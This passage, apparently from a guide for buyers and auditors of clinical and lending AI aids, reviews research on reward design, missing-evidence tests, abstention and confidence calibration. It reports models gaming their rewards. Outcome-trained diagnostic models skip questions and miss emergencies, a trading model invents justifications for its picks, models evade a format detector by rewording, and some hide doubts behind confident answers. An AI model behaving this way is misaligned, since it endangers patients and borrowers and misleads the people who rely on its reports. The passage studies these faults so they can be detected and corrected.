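The hasty policy earns more because it saves 0.15 in questions on every case and loses a full point on only one case in twenty. To change the ranking, the developer could make a missed emergency score $-L$ instead of 0. The hasty policy then averages

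$$0.95 - 0.05L - 0.05 = 0.90 - 0.05L,$$

which is below 0.80 only if $L$ is greater than 2. A missed emergency must therefore cost more than twice what a correct action earns. If only 1% of cases were emergencies, $L$ would have to exceed 14.

The developer could instead change the mix of training cases or the amount of reward deducted for each question. With no penalty, the careful policy earns more reward once emergencies make up over 15% of the training cases, or once the deduction per question is below about 0.017. An auditor who knows these three numbers can do this calculation without seeing the model.

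Under GRPO, even a large penalty for missing an emergency may fail to make the model careful, because the algorithm divides by the spread of rewards among attempts at the same case. If four of eight attempts at an emergency are careful and four are hasty, the careful ones get an advantage of +1 and the hasty ones −1, whether the penalty for a miss is 2 points or 200. Routine cases, which are 19 times as common, give the +1 to hasty attempts and the −1 to careful ones. The developer would have to make emergencies much more common in training or stop dividing by the spread.

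### Outcome rewards in three simulated clinical tasks

Murphy and Saenz looked for this kind of shortcut in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*. They used GRPO to train MedGemma-4B, a medical language model with 4 billion parameters, on three simulated tasks:

- In *refill triage*, the model decides whether to renew, change or refuse a prescription, or refer the request to someone else. It can ask about 12 findings, such as declining kidney function.
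- In *acute diagnostics*, it decides between routine evaluation, an intermediate step and emergency treatment for chest or abdominal pain. It can ask about 18 findings.
- In *dosing titration*, it chooses one of three intensities of anticoagulant treatment, weighing the risk of a clot against the risk of bleeding. It can ask about six findings.

The model starts with almost no information and asks for one finding at a time. A program reports whether each finding is present. The case ends when the model commits to an action, which earns a score based on the patient's true condition, minus 0.03 for each question. For example, an action worth 0.90 after three questions earns 0.81. Since Murphy and Saenz wrote the simulator, they could calculate the best sequence of questions and actions and compare the model with it.

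The test of the diagnostic task used 60 new cases, with 12 attempts at each. In the table below, a case counts as solved if at least one attempt came within 0.03 of the best possible reward.

| Training | Average reward, all cases | Average reward, high-risk cases | Moderate-risk cases solved | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome reward | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1.8 |
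| Process reward | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 2.1 |

The best possible procedure asks about 3.9 questions. Training on outcomes alone raised the average reward, but the model asked fewer questions and did worse on high-risk patients. In one case of dangerous abdominal pain, the best procedure was to gather four findings and start emergency treatment, for a reward of 0.83. The outcome-trained model's most common response, in six of 12 attempts, was to ask one question and admit the patient, for a reward of 0.17.

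The evidence on high-risk patients is limited because only two of the 60 cases were high-risk. The untrained model could solve one of them, and one of three outcome-trained models could no longer solve it. The 35 moderate-risk cases are better evidence for the process reward, although their results also varied considerably between training runs.

The refill task showed a similar pattern, although Murphy and Saenz first trained the model on example dialogues that demonstrated careful questioning. After that training, the model asked 2.8 questions per case and averaged 0.195 on high-risk patients. After further training with an outcome reward, its overall average rose from 0.318 to 0.431, but it asked only 1.3 questions per case and its high-risk average fell to 0.032. A vendor reporting only the overall average would have presented this as an improvement. A process reward did little better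 here, with a high-risk average of 0.043.

These simulated patients are much simpler than real ones. Each finding is either present or absent, and the patients never give a vague or mistaken answer. Murphy and Saenz set the scores for each action by hand, without having clinical experts validate them, and ran most comparisons once. The results are weak evidence of how a larger commercial model would perform. The shortcut is a more general concern because it follows from penalizing questions when emergencies are rare.

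### What a process reward changed

The process reward in the table gives credit for questions that reduce uncertainty about the patient's condition:

$$R_{\text{train}} = U - 0.03\,n + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{n} \left(H_{t-1} - H_t\right)$$

$U$ is the score for the final action, and $n$ is the number of questions. $H_t$ is the entropy after answer $t$, which measures how uncertain the patient's condition still is. $\lambda$ is the weight given to the credit. A repeated question leaves the entropy unchanged, so it earns no credit. Murphy and Saenz used the extra term only in training and tested every model on the original reward, so the process-trained models could not score well simply by collecting credit.

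The right weight depended on the task. In dosing, a useful question reduced entropy by about 0.33, so $\lambda$ had to be at least 0.09 for the credit to offset the penalty for asking. The results fit this estimate. The model asked 1.2 questions per case with a weight of 0.03, 2.7 with 0.1, and 4.1 with 0.2, against an ideal of about 2.8. Better questioning did not raise the final reward, which averaged −0.036 with a weight of 0.1 and −0.012 with an outcome reward alone. In this task, even the best questioning gained only 0.075 over always choosing the same treatment.

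Entropy is also an imperfect guide to which questions matter, as Murphy and Saenz acknowledge. Suppose a patient has a 5% chance of an emergency and one answer raises it to 50%. That answer increases uncertainty, so the formula deducts credit for what may have been the most useful question.

Murphy and Saenz also tried rewarding evidence gathering and the final decision in separate phases. At its best point in training, this model solved both high-risk diagnostic cases, but the researchers had used the test cases to choose that point. By the end of training, it solved only one and asked 5.0 questions per case. It also became worse at stopping when it should, and the share of low-risk cases it solved fell from 48% to 4%.

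Neither form of process reward made up for high-risk examples missing from earlier training. Murphy and Saenz removed 70% of these examples from the dialogues used to prepare the model. The model then averaged 0.337 over 200 new cases but −0.285 on the 14 high-risk ones. Rewarding useful questions during training raised the high-risk average to 0.092, but the share of high-risk cases that the model could solve in 12 attempts fell from 100% to 14%. When they removed all the high-risk examples, the model never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning had no instances of that choice to reinforce. An auditor should therefore ask about the example dialogues as well as the reward.

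### When more than one treatment is defensible

Murphy and Saenz could calculate the right action for each simulated patient. *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues, 2026) used records of real patients, for whom oncologists may reasonably choose different treatments. The records covered 950 patients at the University of California, San Francisco, with 665 used for training and 142 for the final test. The model, based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, starts from a one-line summary and has five turns to request facts from the record and recommend a first treatment.

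A language model, GPT-5.2, reads the whole exchange and gives up to five points each for gathering information, choosing a treatment and reasoning from the evidence. The reward is

$$r = \frac{r_{\text{info}} + r_{\text{treatment}} + r_{\text{reasoning}}}{15} - 0.2\,e - 0.4\,m$$

where $e$ is 1 if the model made a formatting error, $m$ is 1 if it ran out of turns without a recommendation, and each is otherwise 0. The marking instructions penalize both a premature recommendation and unnecessary questions.

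Adding the three scores loses information. A model that gathers evidence well but picks the wrong treatment can get the same total as one that gathers little evidence but picks the right treatment. Chen and colleagues therefore compared GRPO with a variant called GDPO, which calculates a separate advantage for each part of the reward and then adds the advantages.

| Model | Information (0–5) | Treatment (0–5) | Reasoning (0–5) | Requests per case | Overall reward |
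|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 2.12 | 1.88 | 1.93 | 9.0 | 0.339 |
| Llama, GRPO | 2.75 | 3.37 | 2.69 | 4.3 | 0.571 |
| Llama, GDPO | 2.95 | 3.45 | 2.79 | 11.2 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.98 | 2.70 | 3.02 | 38.4 | 0.512 |

Training did improve information gathering here. GRPO halved the number of requests and GDPO increased it, yet both raised the information score, so the number of requests alone does not explain the gain. Unlike the outcome reward in the simulated tasks, the reward here gave a third of its points for how the model gathered evidence.

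The best trained model's lead over GPT-5.2 is less impressive than it looks, because about two-thirds of it comes from the penalty GPT-5.2 received for failing to make a recommendation in about 17% of attempts.

The five audit questions also reveal weaknesses. The reference was one oncologist's recorded decision, which GPT-5.2 extracted from the notes. GPT-5.2 was also the verifier in training and graded the final test, so any preference it has for a certain style of answer would affect both. Four oncologists who answered 34 of the test cases averaged only 2.9 out of 5 for treatment, which suggests the score partly measures agreement with one oncologist's decision. The cases came from patients who had received chemotherapy, so the model had little chance to learn when not to recommend it.

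The training reward did not score dosage because the notes did not record it consistently, so a hospital should not rely on this training for advice on doses. When the model requested something that was not in the record, the system returned the nearest available item instead of reporting that it was missing. This prepares the model poorly for use in a product that must notice missing results.

### Market returns as a reward

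A developer might train the loan assistant with repayment as the reward, which is easy to verify but depends partly on luck. Share prices are also easy to verify but depend even more on luck. *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used them to train Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model. The model reads a day's financial news and market data, picks stocks and explains its choices. The basic reward is how far the picks beat a market index over the next ten days.

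Sun and colleagues trained on Chinese stocks from July 2024 to June 2025. They tested on Chinese and US stocks from July to October 2025.

| Training reward | Return, Chinese stocks | Invented claims, Chinese stocks | Return, US stocks | Invented claims, US stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 32.6% | 1.9% | 16.9% | 6.9% |
| Market return only | 37.6% | 22.5% | 12.6% | 14.1% |
| Return plus a reasoning score | 39.4% | 0.4% | 11.4% | 9.2% |
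| Return scaled by the reasoning score | 37.8% | 0.1% | 15.3% | 8.0% |

When market return was the only reward, the model earned more on Chinese stocks, but a score for how well its evidence, reasoning and decisions agreed fell from 0.90 to 0.44, and its rate of invented claims rose about twelvefold. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to buy stocks that had recently done well and make up reasons afterwards. The results show the invented reasons directly, but the momentum-following is an interpretation, though the poorer US returns are consistent with it.

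Their remedy has a language model judge whether the retrieved evidence supports the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the evidence supports the decision. The average of the three is a reasoning score $s$ between 0 and 1. Multiplying the return by $s$ seems natural but has a flaw. On a stock that loses 4%, an explanation with a score of 0 would turn the loss into a reward of 0, so poor reasoning would pay. When Sun and colleagues tried it, the average score was 0.71 on profitable picks and 0.58 on losing ones. They therefore used two formulas:

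$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} r\,(0.5 + s) & \text{if the return } r \text{ is positive} \\ r\,(2 - s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A 4% gain now adds between 2 and 6 points and a 4% loss subtracts between 4 and 8, so better reasoning raises the score in both cases.

This nearly eliminated invented claims on Chinese stocks. On US stocks, every trained version earned less on average and invented more than the untrained model, although chance could explain the difference for the best trained version. The test covered only four months of rising markets. Sun and colleagues stopped training at a preset point and leave open whether longer training would have taught the model to fool the judge.

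A loan assistant trained on repayments from one good year could develop the same fault. If most restaurants repaid that year, the model might learn to favor restaurants and then justify its recommendations with whatever figures were in the accounts. The credit officer would see a well-argued draft. An auditor should ask which years the loans came from and whether the reward also checked the stated reasons against the documents. A bank can run similar checks on finished drafts after training.

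### Rewards for format and for several clinical aims

Judging content with a language model is expensive and may introduce the judge's errors. Some developers have instead added simple rules to the reward. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, targeted two behaviors that Zhang and colleagues had seen in their medical model: giving the answer at the start of the reasoning, and writing the reasoning outside its designated section. The composite reward gives 1 point for a correct answer in the right format and deducts points for each behavior. To detect an early answer, a program measures how closely the reasoning resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is".

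With Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model, the rate of these violations fell from 23% to 5% on questions like those in training and from 45% to 20% on unfamiliar ones, with no loss of accuracy. With a Llama model of similar size, violations fell from 11% to 6% on familiar questions but rose from 32% to 36% on unfamiliar ones, where accuracy fell from 20% to 15%. Each test had only 200 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Tarek and Beheshti also counted violations with the same kind of detector they had used in the reward, which would have missed a model that had learned to reveal its answer in other words. Zhang and colleagues had already seen a model change its wording in that way.

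*Clinical-R1* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a reward with several clinical aims. A correct answer to an examination question earns 10 points. The model earns 1 more for separating quick impressions from step-by-step analysis, 0.5 more if its conclusion refers back to that analysis, and up to 0.5 more for keeping to relevant text. These are the results for a 3-billion-parameter model on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions.

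| Training | Accuracy | Patient findings linked to conclusions, per answer | Invented claims, per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 3.9 | 0.69 |
| Correct answers and basic format (GRPO) | 50.4% | 4.1 | 1.21 |
| Several clinical aims | 52.4% | 5.4 | 1.06 |

The added aims improved accuracy slightly and made the explanations refer more often to the patient's findings. They also reduced invented claims compared with ordinary GRPO, but the model still invented more than before training. The same was true on two other sets of questions. The rules can check whether a conclusion refers to the analysis, but not whether the analysis is true, so a false statement about the patient can earn the extra half point. Gu and colleagues report that training could be unstable, and they relied on language models to count the claims. They tested only examination questions, so their results don't show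 whether the model would ask for the right information.

Of these remedies, a process reward for gathering evidence comes closest to what the diagnostic aid needs, provided the developer tunes it to the task and includes enough emergencies. The loan assistant has a greater need for a reward that checks reasons against documents. Format rules are easy to apply and make text more readable, but they give a buyer little evidence of sound judgement. Developers can also reward honest statements of confidence, though none of these studies did.

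### When the vendor will not disclose the reward

Many buyers will get no answers to the five questions, because the vendor keeps the reward secret or does not know it. A buyer can still ask for less sensitive information, such as the share of emergencies in the training cases, the verifier's two error rates and a few dozen scored transcripts under a confidentiality agreement. The contract can require the vendor to give notice whenever it changes the reward or the underlying model.

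Vendors can keep much better records than most publish. Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) linked each item of example reasoning for SafeMed-R1, a Chinese medical model, to clinicians' scores, edits and rulings on disagreements. At least two licensed clinicians approved each of the 311,088 items kept. A buyer with access to such records could look up how clinicians had corrected examples about chest pain.

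The project used 160 physicians over two months. If they gave all the approvals, they averaged about 3,900 each, or roughly 65 a day with no days off. A buyer should ask how long each review took and how often reviewers disagreed.

If the vendor discloses nothing, the buyer can look for signs of a poor reward in the model's behavior. Murphy and Saenz checked their models for seven faults that a clinic can also look for in transcripts.

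| Fault | What it might look like in the diagnostic aid |
|---|---|
| Blind commitment | It gives a diagnosis without asking for any missing finding |
| One-question collapse | It asks for one test and then decides, whatever the complaint |
| Premature commitment | It proposes discharge before a needed troponin result is back |
| Unsupported escalation | It proposes a transfer to hospital with no finding to justify it |
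| Hedging | It proposes a short period of observation for almost everyone, including emergencies |
| Over-gathering | It asks for many tests for a mild stomach upset |
| High-risk regression | A new version does better on average but worse on emergencies |

The clinic should run each case several times and judge the typical run, because an aid that is hasty in eleven runs out of twelve can still produce one good run. The test cases should also include far more emergencies than a random sample of visits would contain. If the aid usually decides after one question, its training reward may have penalized questions or scored only the final answer. There are other possible causes, such as the vendor's instructions to the model, but the clinic can act on the fault without knowing its cause.

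Buyers should not assume that an undisclosed reward was sound. The clinic could assume that training rewarded only the diagnostic aid's final diagnosis, and leave chest pain out of the intended use until the clinic's own tests show that the aid asks for the information it needs. The bank could make the same assumption about the loan assistant and have reviewers trace every stated reason in a sample of drafts back to the applicant's documents.

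## Testing the model on incomplete evidence

A patient's record in the first hour, or a loan file on the day it arrives, often lacks information that would settle the decision, whereas an exam question supplies everything needed to answer it. In a removal test, the evaluator takes complete cases, removes one decisive item at a time, and records whether the model asks for the item, defers (hands the case to a person without a recommendation), states an assumption, or answers as if nothing were missing. The test requires no information from the vendor, so a buyer who could not find out how the developer rewarded the model can still use it.

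### Running a removal test

An item is decisive if different plausible values would call for different actions. For a 58-year-old man with chest pain, an ECG that shows a heart attack calls for immediate transfer, while a normal one calls for blood tests and observation. Last year's cholesterol result changes neither plan. For a restaurant that wants to borrow $200,000, the cash-flow statement is decisive if it could show either that the restaurant can comfortably make the repayments or that it has left suppliers unpaid for months.

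1. Draw complete cases from past work that fits the intended use.
2. Ask specialists to rate each item as essential, helpful or irrelevant to the decision, the scale that *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) uses for medical questions, and remove only essential items.
3. Remove the item wherever it occurs. A referral letter may repeat the ECG finding, and a model can partly rebuild a cash-flow statement from balance sheets and bank statements.
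4. Have someone who has not seen the full case confirm that the remaining evidence leaves the decision open.
5. Run the complete and reduced versions several times each, with the instructions that staff will use.

With 40 cases, three removals per case and five runs, the evaluator gets 600 responses to reduced cases and 200 to complete ones.

The fourth step matters because automatic deletion often produces flawed test prompts. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the last message in 50 health conversations and gave the rest to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In an audit of 33 shortened prompts, 14 were still answerable, and seven were rewriting or administrative tasks in which missing clinical facts hardly mattered. In 24, the cut fell in the middle of a word, which may alert a model that text is missing.

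Evaluators can also vary how an item goes missing. For questions about long documents, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes hiding half the pages that hold the evidence and cropping the rest, or corrupting the numbers. The bank could drop a page from one file and blur the figures in another, as a bad scan would. The clinic could mark a troponin result "pending" in some cases and omit it without comment in others.

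The reduced case should be as long as a real record. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) includes 1,500 questions about facts missing from the patient's record, so the only correct reply is that the information is insufficient. These are the shares of correct replies.

| Model | Given the last visit only | Given the full record |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.5% | 69.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 99.4% | 90.7% |
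| Claude Sonnet | 92.6% | 74.7% |

All four did worse with the full record. This may be because a longer record contains more facts that resemble the missing one, but the figures do not establish the cause. A clinic that tests the aid on one-paragraph summaries will probably overestimate how often the aid detects a missing fact.

### Scoring the responses

The two invented systems need slightly different scores, because a stated assumption is riskier in an urgent case.

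| Response | Diagnostic aid, ECG removed | Loan assistant, cash-flow statement removed | Aid's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the item | Proposes an ECG as the next step | Requests the statement before assessing the risk | 1 | 1 |
| Defers without naming it | Gives no diagnosis | Gives no assessment | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| States an assumption | Suggests reflux, if the ECG is normal | Calls the risk moderate, if cash flow covers repayments | 0 | 0.5 |
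| Answers as if nothing were missing | Suggests reflux and discharge | Calls the risk moderate | −1 | −1 |

A credit officer usually has days to obtain a missing document, so a draft that includes its conditions is useful. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) makes the same point about business decisions, noting that a test that rewards only abstention gives no credit for a partial answer that identifies the missing evidence. A clinician in a hurry, however, may read "reflux" and overlook its condition. The aid should still earn full credit if its proposed action would be right whatever the ECG showed. Where the intended-use statement requires deferral, as it does when vital signs are missing, only deferral should earn a score of 1.

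Suppose that each system gives 100 responses to reduced cases, with these invented results.

| System | Asks | Defers | States an assumption | Answers as if complete | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid, first version | 60 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Aid, second version | 73 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 0.46 |
| Loan assistant | 30 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 0.35 |

The second version of the aid has the higher average score, but it fails to address the missing ECG more often. The clinic should therefore set a separate limit on how often the aid treats an incomplete case as complete. It also needs the results from the unaltered cases, where a request or a deferral counts as unnecessary.

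A model may notice that evidence is missing but misidentify it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) therefore counts correct abstentions and correct reasons for abstaining separately. In the table above, a model that requests a chest X-ray when the ECG is missing should not earn the full point.

The people marking the answers will disagree more about these cases than about ordinary ones. HealthBench is a set of health conversations with physicians' scores, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases with missing context or ambiguous wording. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where medical knowledge itself was uncertain, and in 13.2% of cases with neither kind of uncertainty. Evaluators can reduce this disagreement by writing down, before the test, which item is missing and which responses are acceptable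 without it.

They should also score the model's description of uncertainty separately from its final label. In *AcuityBench* (2026), a physician reviewed GPT-5.4's answers on how urgently 20 highly ambiguous cases needed care. The physician agreed with the model's label in only 10 cases, but rated its description of the uncertainty at least 4 out of 5 in all 20. The physician agreed with an expert panel's median rating in only 6, so a physician's disagreement with the model's label is weak evidence against the model.

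Using a language model to mark responses makes results look better than they are. Afrasyab had four models judge whether responses handled missing information appropriately, and compared their judgments with those of two independent clinicians. In the 28 responses where the audit found that necessary clinical facts were actually missing, the models rated 21% overconfident on average, while the clinicians rated 32% and 54% overconfident. The model judges also tended to favor models from their own provider, enough to change which model looked safest. The sample is small, but the clinic should have its own staff mark at least the chest-pain cases.

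### Tests in which the model must ask for evidence

A sequential-diagnosis benchmark gives the model very little information at the start, and the model decides what to request and when to stop. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced SDBench, a benchmark of this kind built from published teaching cases. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only when the person or model under test requests it. The evaluators then score the diagnosis and add up the price of the tests.

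Physicians with a median of 12 years' experience diagnosed 20% of the cases correctly, at an average cost of $2,963. MAI-DxO, a system built on language models and designed with physicians, achieved better combinations of accuracy and cost than the physicians or commercial models. Teaching cases are much harder than the usual cases at an urgent-care clinic, so these figures are weak evidence of how the invented aid would compare with its users.

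The Gatekeeper can also make up a plausible result for a test that the original case does not mention. Because every request gets an answer, the clinic cannot use the benchmark to learn what a model does when a result is unavailable, and needs removal tests for that.

More requests do not always produce better evidence. In the colon cancer study by Chen and colleagues, the four oncologists made 9.4 requests per case and GPT-5.2 made 37.8 on the same cases, yet both scored about 3.0 out of 5 for gathering information. In a hospital, some of those extra requests would be tests that take staff time and money.

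The nearest financial equivalent is FinRisk-Ask, from *FinRiskAtlas*. Zhong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used 104 completed risk reviews to reconstruct 680 moments when a professional reviewer either asked for more evidence or proceeded. The model sees only what the reviewer had at that moment. On the main measure, it earns credit only if it asks for more evidence when the reviewer did and its request matches a need that experts confirmed from evidence that arrived later.

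Across 33 model configurations, those that asked for information more often did not necessarily ask for the right information. For example, an assistant might request a firm's tax returns when the unresolved question was who owned the firm. Reviewers had asked for information in 583 of the 680 moments, so a model that always asks would match their choice of whether to ask 86% of the time. A bank that copies the design should therefore include many more files that are ready for a decision.

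Other financial benchmarks test missing evidence less directly or not at all. *FinanceComplexQA* (2026) rewrites questions that need outside information until the documents contain enough evidence to answer them. *Show Your Work* (2026) contains 1,000 questions on US company filings, of which 875 are answerable, and requires a word-for-word quotation with each answer. Its "confident-wrong rate" counts wrong figures that pass every automatic check, but only for answerable questions. A bank using it should also count how often a model invents a figure for the 125 unanswerable questions, because a missing cash-flow statement could lead to the same error.

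### Script concordance tests

A model may request the right test and then give the result too much weight. A script concordance test, which medical schools developed to assess judgement under uncertainty, can detect this. The candidate reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, receives one new finding, and rates how much it changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

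Suppose a patient with a possible heart attack has had chest pain for an hour, and the first troponin result is normal. Because troponin takes hours to rise, most physicians might answer −1, meaning the result makes a heart attack only somewhat less likely. In the usual scoring method, the expert panel's most common answer earns 1 point, and other answers earn credit in proportion to how many panel members chose them. If six of ten panel members choose −1, three choose 0 and one chooses −2, those answers earn 1, 0.5 and about 0.17. An aid that answers −2, meaning much less likely, may then propose discharging the patient too early.

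*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study in which McCoy and colleagues gave such tests to language models. Even reasoning models scored substantially lower on them than on multiple-choice examinations. They chose −2 and +2 too often and rarely chose 0. Training that rewards only a final answer may encourage this because it doesn't reward a modest change of opinion by itself, but the study did not test the cause.

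A clinic can write its own test items. In *ER-Reason* (2025), an emergency physician wrote them from real patient notes, with new evidence arriving at triage, at the physician's evaluation and at admission. Two other physicians rated each step independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The bank could do the same with credit officers, who might write an item on how much losing one customer changes the chance of default.

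### How reasoning training affects abstention

There is fairly good evidence that training models to reason makes them less likely to abstain when a question has no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Declining to answer, expressing uncertainty and pointing out what was missing all counted as abstention. On MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing context, models almost never abstained.

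The researchers compared two ordinary models with the reasoning models that developers had built from them. The reasoning models abstained from answering 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science. Their written reasoning often contained doubts that their final answers left out, so a clinician who saw only the recommendation would not know about those doubts.

Both reasoning models had learned from solutions written by other models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLVR. Kirichenko and colleagues came closer to isolating it with copies of Tulu 3 that its developers had released from successive stages of training, and found that abstention fell after the RLVR stage. An instruction describing when not to answer improved abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, which is one reason to test a product with its actual instructions.

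*CLEAR* (2026) provides some evidence in the other direction. The researchers replaced the correct option in medical questions with "None of the above" and tested 17 models. Most chose that option more often when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. Both results can hold, because *CLEAR* changed how a model answered, while Kirichenko and colleagues compared models with different training. But Kirichenko and colleagues also found that giving a reasoning model more room to reason raised its accuracy while abstention stayed the same or fell, so longer reasoning is not a reliable way to make a model abstain when it should.

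Test results also depend on the answer options the model is given. In *CLEAR*, adding "I don't know" to the options changed models' answers inconsistently. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) replaced the correct answer to clinical questions with "insufficient information", and even the better models chose it in fewer than 40% of cases. A clinic should therefore test the model with the same options for deferring that it will have in use.

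Newer models still have this problem. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. The reasoning models still abstained less reliably than people, and they had a larger gap between answering and abstaining than their non-reasoning counterparts. Afrasyab tested larger commercial models, and the two clinicians judged 46% and 68% of the 28 responses appropriate. These results are far better than those on MediQ, but the tests are too different to show whether models have improved.

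Training can also repair some of the damage. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning anyway. They added a reward that penalizes reasoning after the model has established whether something is missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average and reasoning became 44% shorter, while the models kept their ability to answer. Unlike the penalty that made Murphy and Saenz's models hasty, this one applied to redundant reasoning, not to questions.

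### Rewarding honest confidence

If the model reported how confident it was in each answer, the clinic or bank could decide which cases need more attention. But a reward that depends only on whether the answer is right does not encourage the model to report its confidence accurately. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p$, whether the stated confidence is 50% or 99%. "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so even a wild guess has a higher expected reward.

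Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, corrected this by subtracting a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $q$ is the stated confidence, and $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer earns $1 - (1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. The expected reward is therefore

$$p\left[1 - (1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

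The last term is zero when $q = p$ and reduces the reward otherwise, so reporting the true probability gives the highest expected reward. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected rewards are as follows.

| Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.40 |

If the model reports its confidence honestly, it scores $p^2$ on average, so it still scores highest by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier score would not have this property. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would score higher, at 0.

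To test their reward, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Answering one normally requires two supporting paragraphs. They kept both paragraphs in a third of the examples, removed one from another third and removed both from the rest, so the training set was a large removal test. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence, finding the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps. If a model assigns 90% confidence to 100 answers and 70 are right, and assigns 60% to another 100 and 60 are right, the gaps are 0.20 and 0, and the error is 0.10.

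| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets, the right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse than before training. The Brier term cut the error to about half its level before training, but confidence and accuracy still differed by about 21 percentage points. Prompting the ordinary reasoning model to analyze uncertainty helped much less, lowering its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34. None of the datasets consisted of patient records or loan files, so a buyer cannot assume that the benefits of such training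 would carry over to the aid or the assistant.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that even after calibration training, models tend to state the same few confidence values for right and wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model learns during training only from the confidence values it already produces. If it writes 95% in every attempt, there is no lower figure to reinforce. *RL-ARC* (2026) tries to improve the signal by also using confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning.

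Counting how often repeated runs agree is another way to estimate confidence, but it is slow. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calculates that estimating the frequency of a yes-or-no answer to within 10 percentage points can take 97 runs. Agreement can also be misleading, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

Without a reliable figure from the vendor, a buyer can compare the model's stated confidence with its results on past cases and adjust the confidence to match. If drafts marked 95% have been right 85% of the time, the bank should treat 95% as 85%. According to Roitman, flexible correction methods generally need more than 1,000 cases. The bank also has to fit the correction to the kind of cases it uses the model for, since a correction based on restaurants may fail for haulage firms.

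### When the model should defer

With a reliable confidence figure, an organization can calculate when a human review is worth its cost. Let $p$ be the chance that a recommendation is right, $E$ the cost of an error and $V$ the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is $(1-p)E$. If the reviewer always catches the error, the loss with a review is just $V$. The model should therefore defer when $V$ is less than $(1-p)E$, or

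$$p < 1 - \frac{V}{E}.$$

Suppose checking a loan draft costs the bank $20 of an analyst's time and an error costs $1,000 on average. The check is then worth paying for when the draft's chance of being right is below 1 − 20/1,000, or 98%. At 95%, the expected loss without a check is $50. At 99%, it is $10, which is less than the check costs.

The rule fails if the confidence is wrong. Under the rule, 1,000 drafts marked 98% would pass without review. If that figure is accurate, the bank should expect 20 errors costing $20,000, the same as the cost of reviewing all 1,000 drafts. If only 90% of the drafts are right, it should expect 100 errors costing $100,000. The bank would then lose an extra $80 per draft and could not tell from the drafts alone.

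Besides being calibrated, the assistant's confidence has to separate strong drafts from weak ones. An assistant that gives every draft 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the rule would send every draft to a reviewer.

It is a strong assumption that the reviewer catches every error, and the evidence on whether reviewers do so belongs in the discussion of which human checks to use. If the reviewer catches only a share $d$ of errors, the threshold becomes $1 - V/(dE)$. If the reviewer catches half of them, the threshold falls from 98% to 96%. The bank would then review fewer drafts, because each review prevents less harm, but more errors would get through. A threshold that is lower for this reason is a sign that the review needs improvement.

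For the most serious errors, the rule gives a confidence threshold too high to verify in practice. If the clinic valued the harm from a missed heart attack at $1 million, a $20 review would be worthwhile whenever the aid's confidence was below 99.998%. Confirming a stated confidence that high would take hundreds of thousands of cases, so a clinician should assess every patient with chest pain, whatever confidence the aid states.

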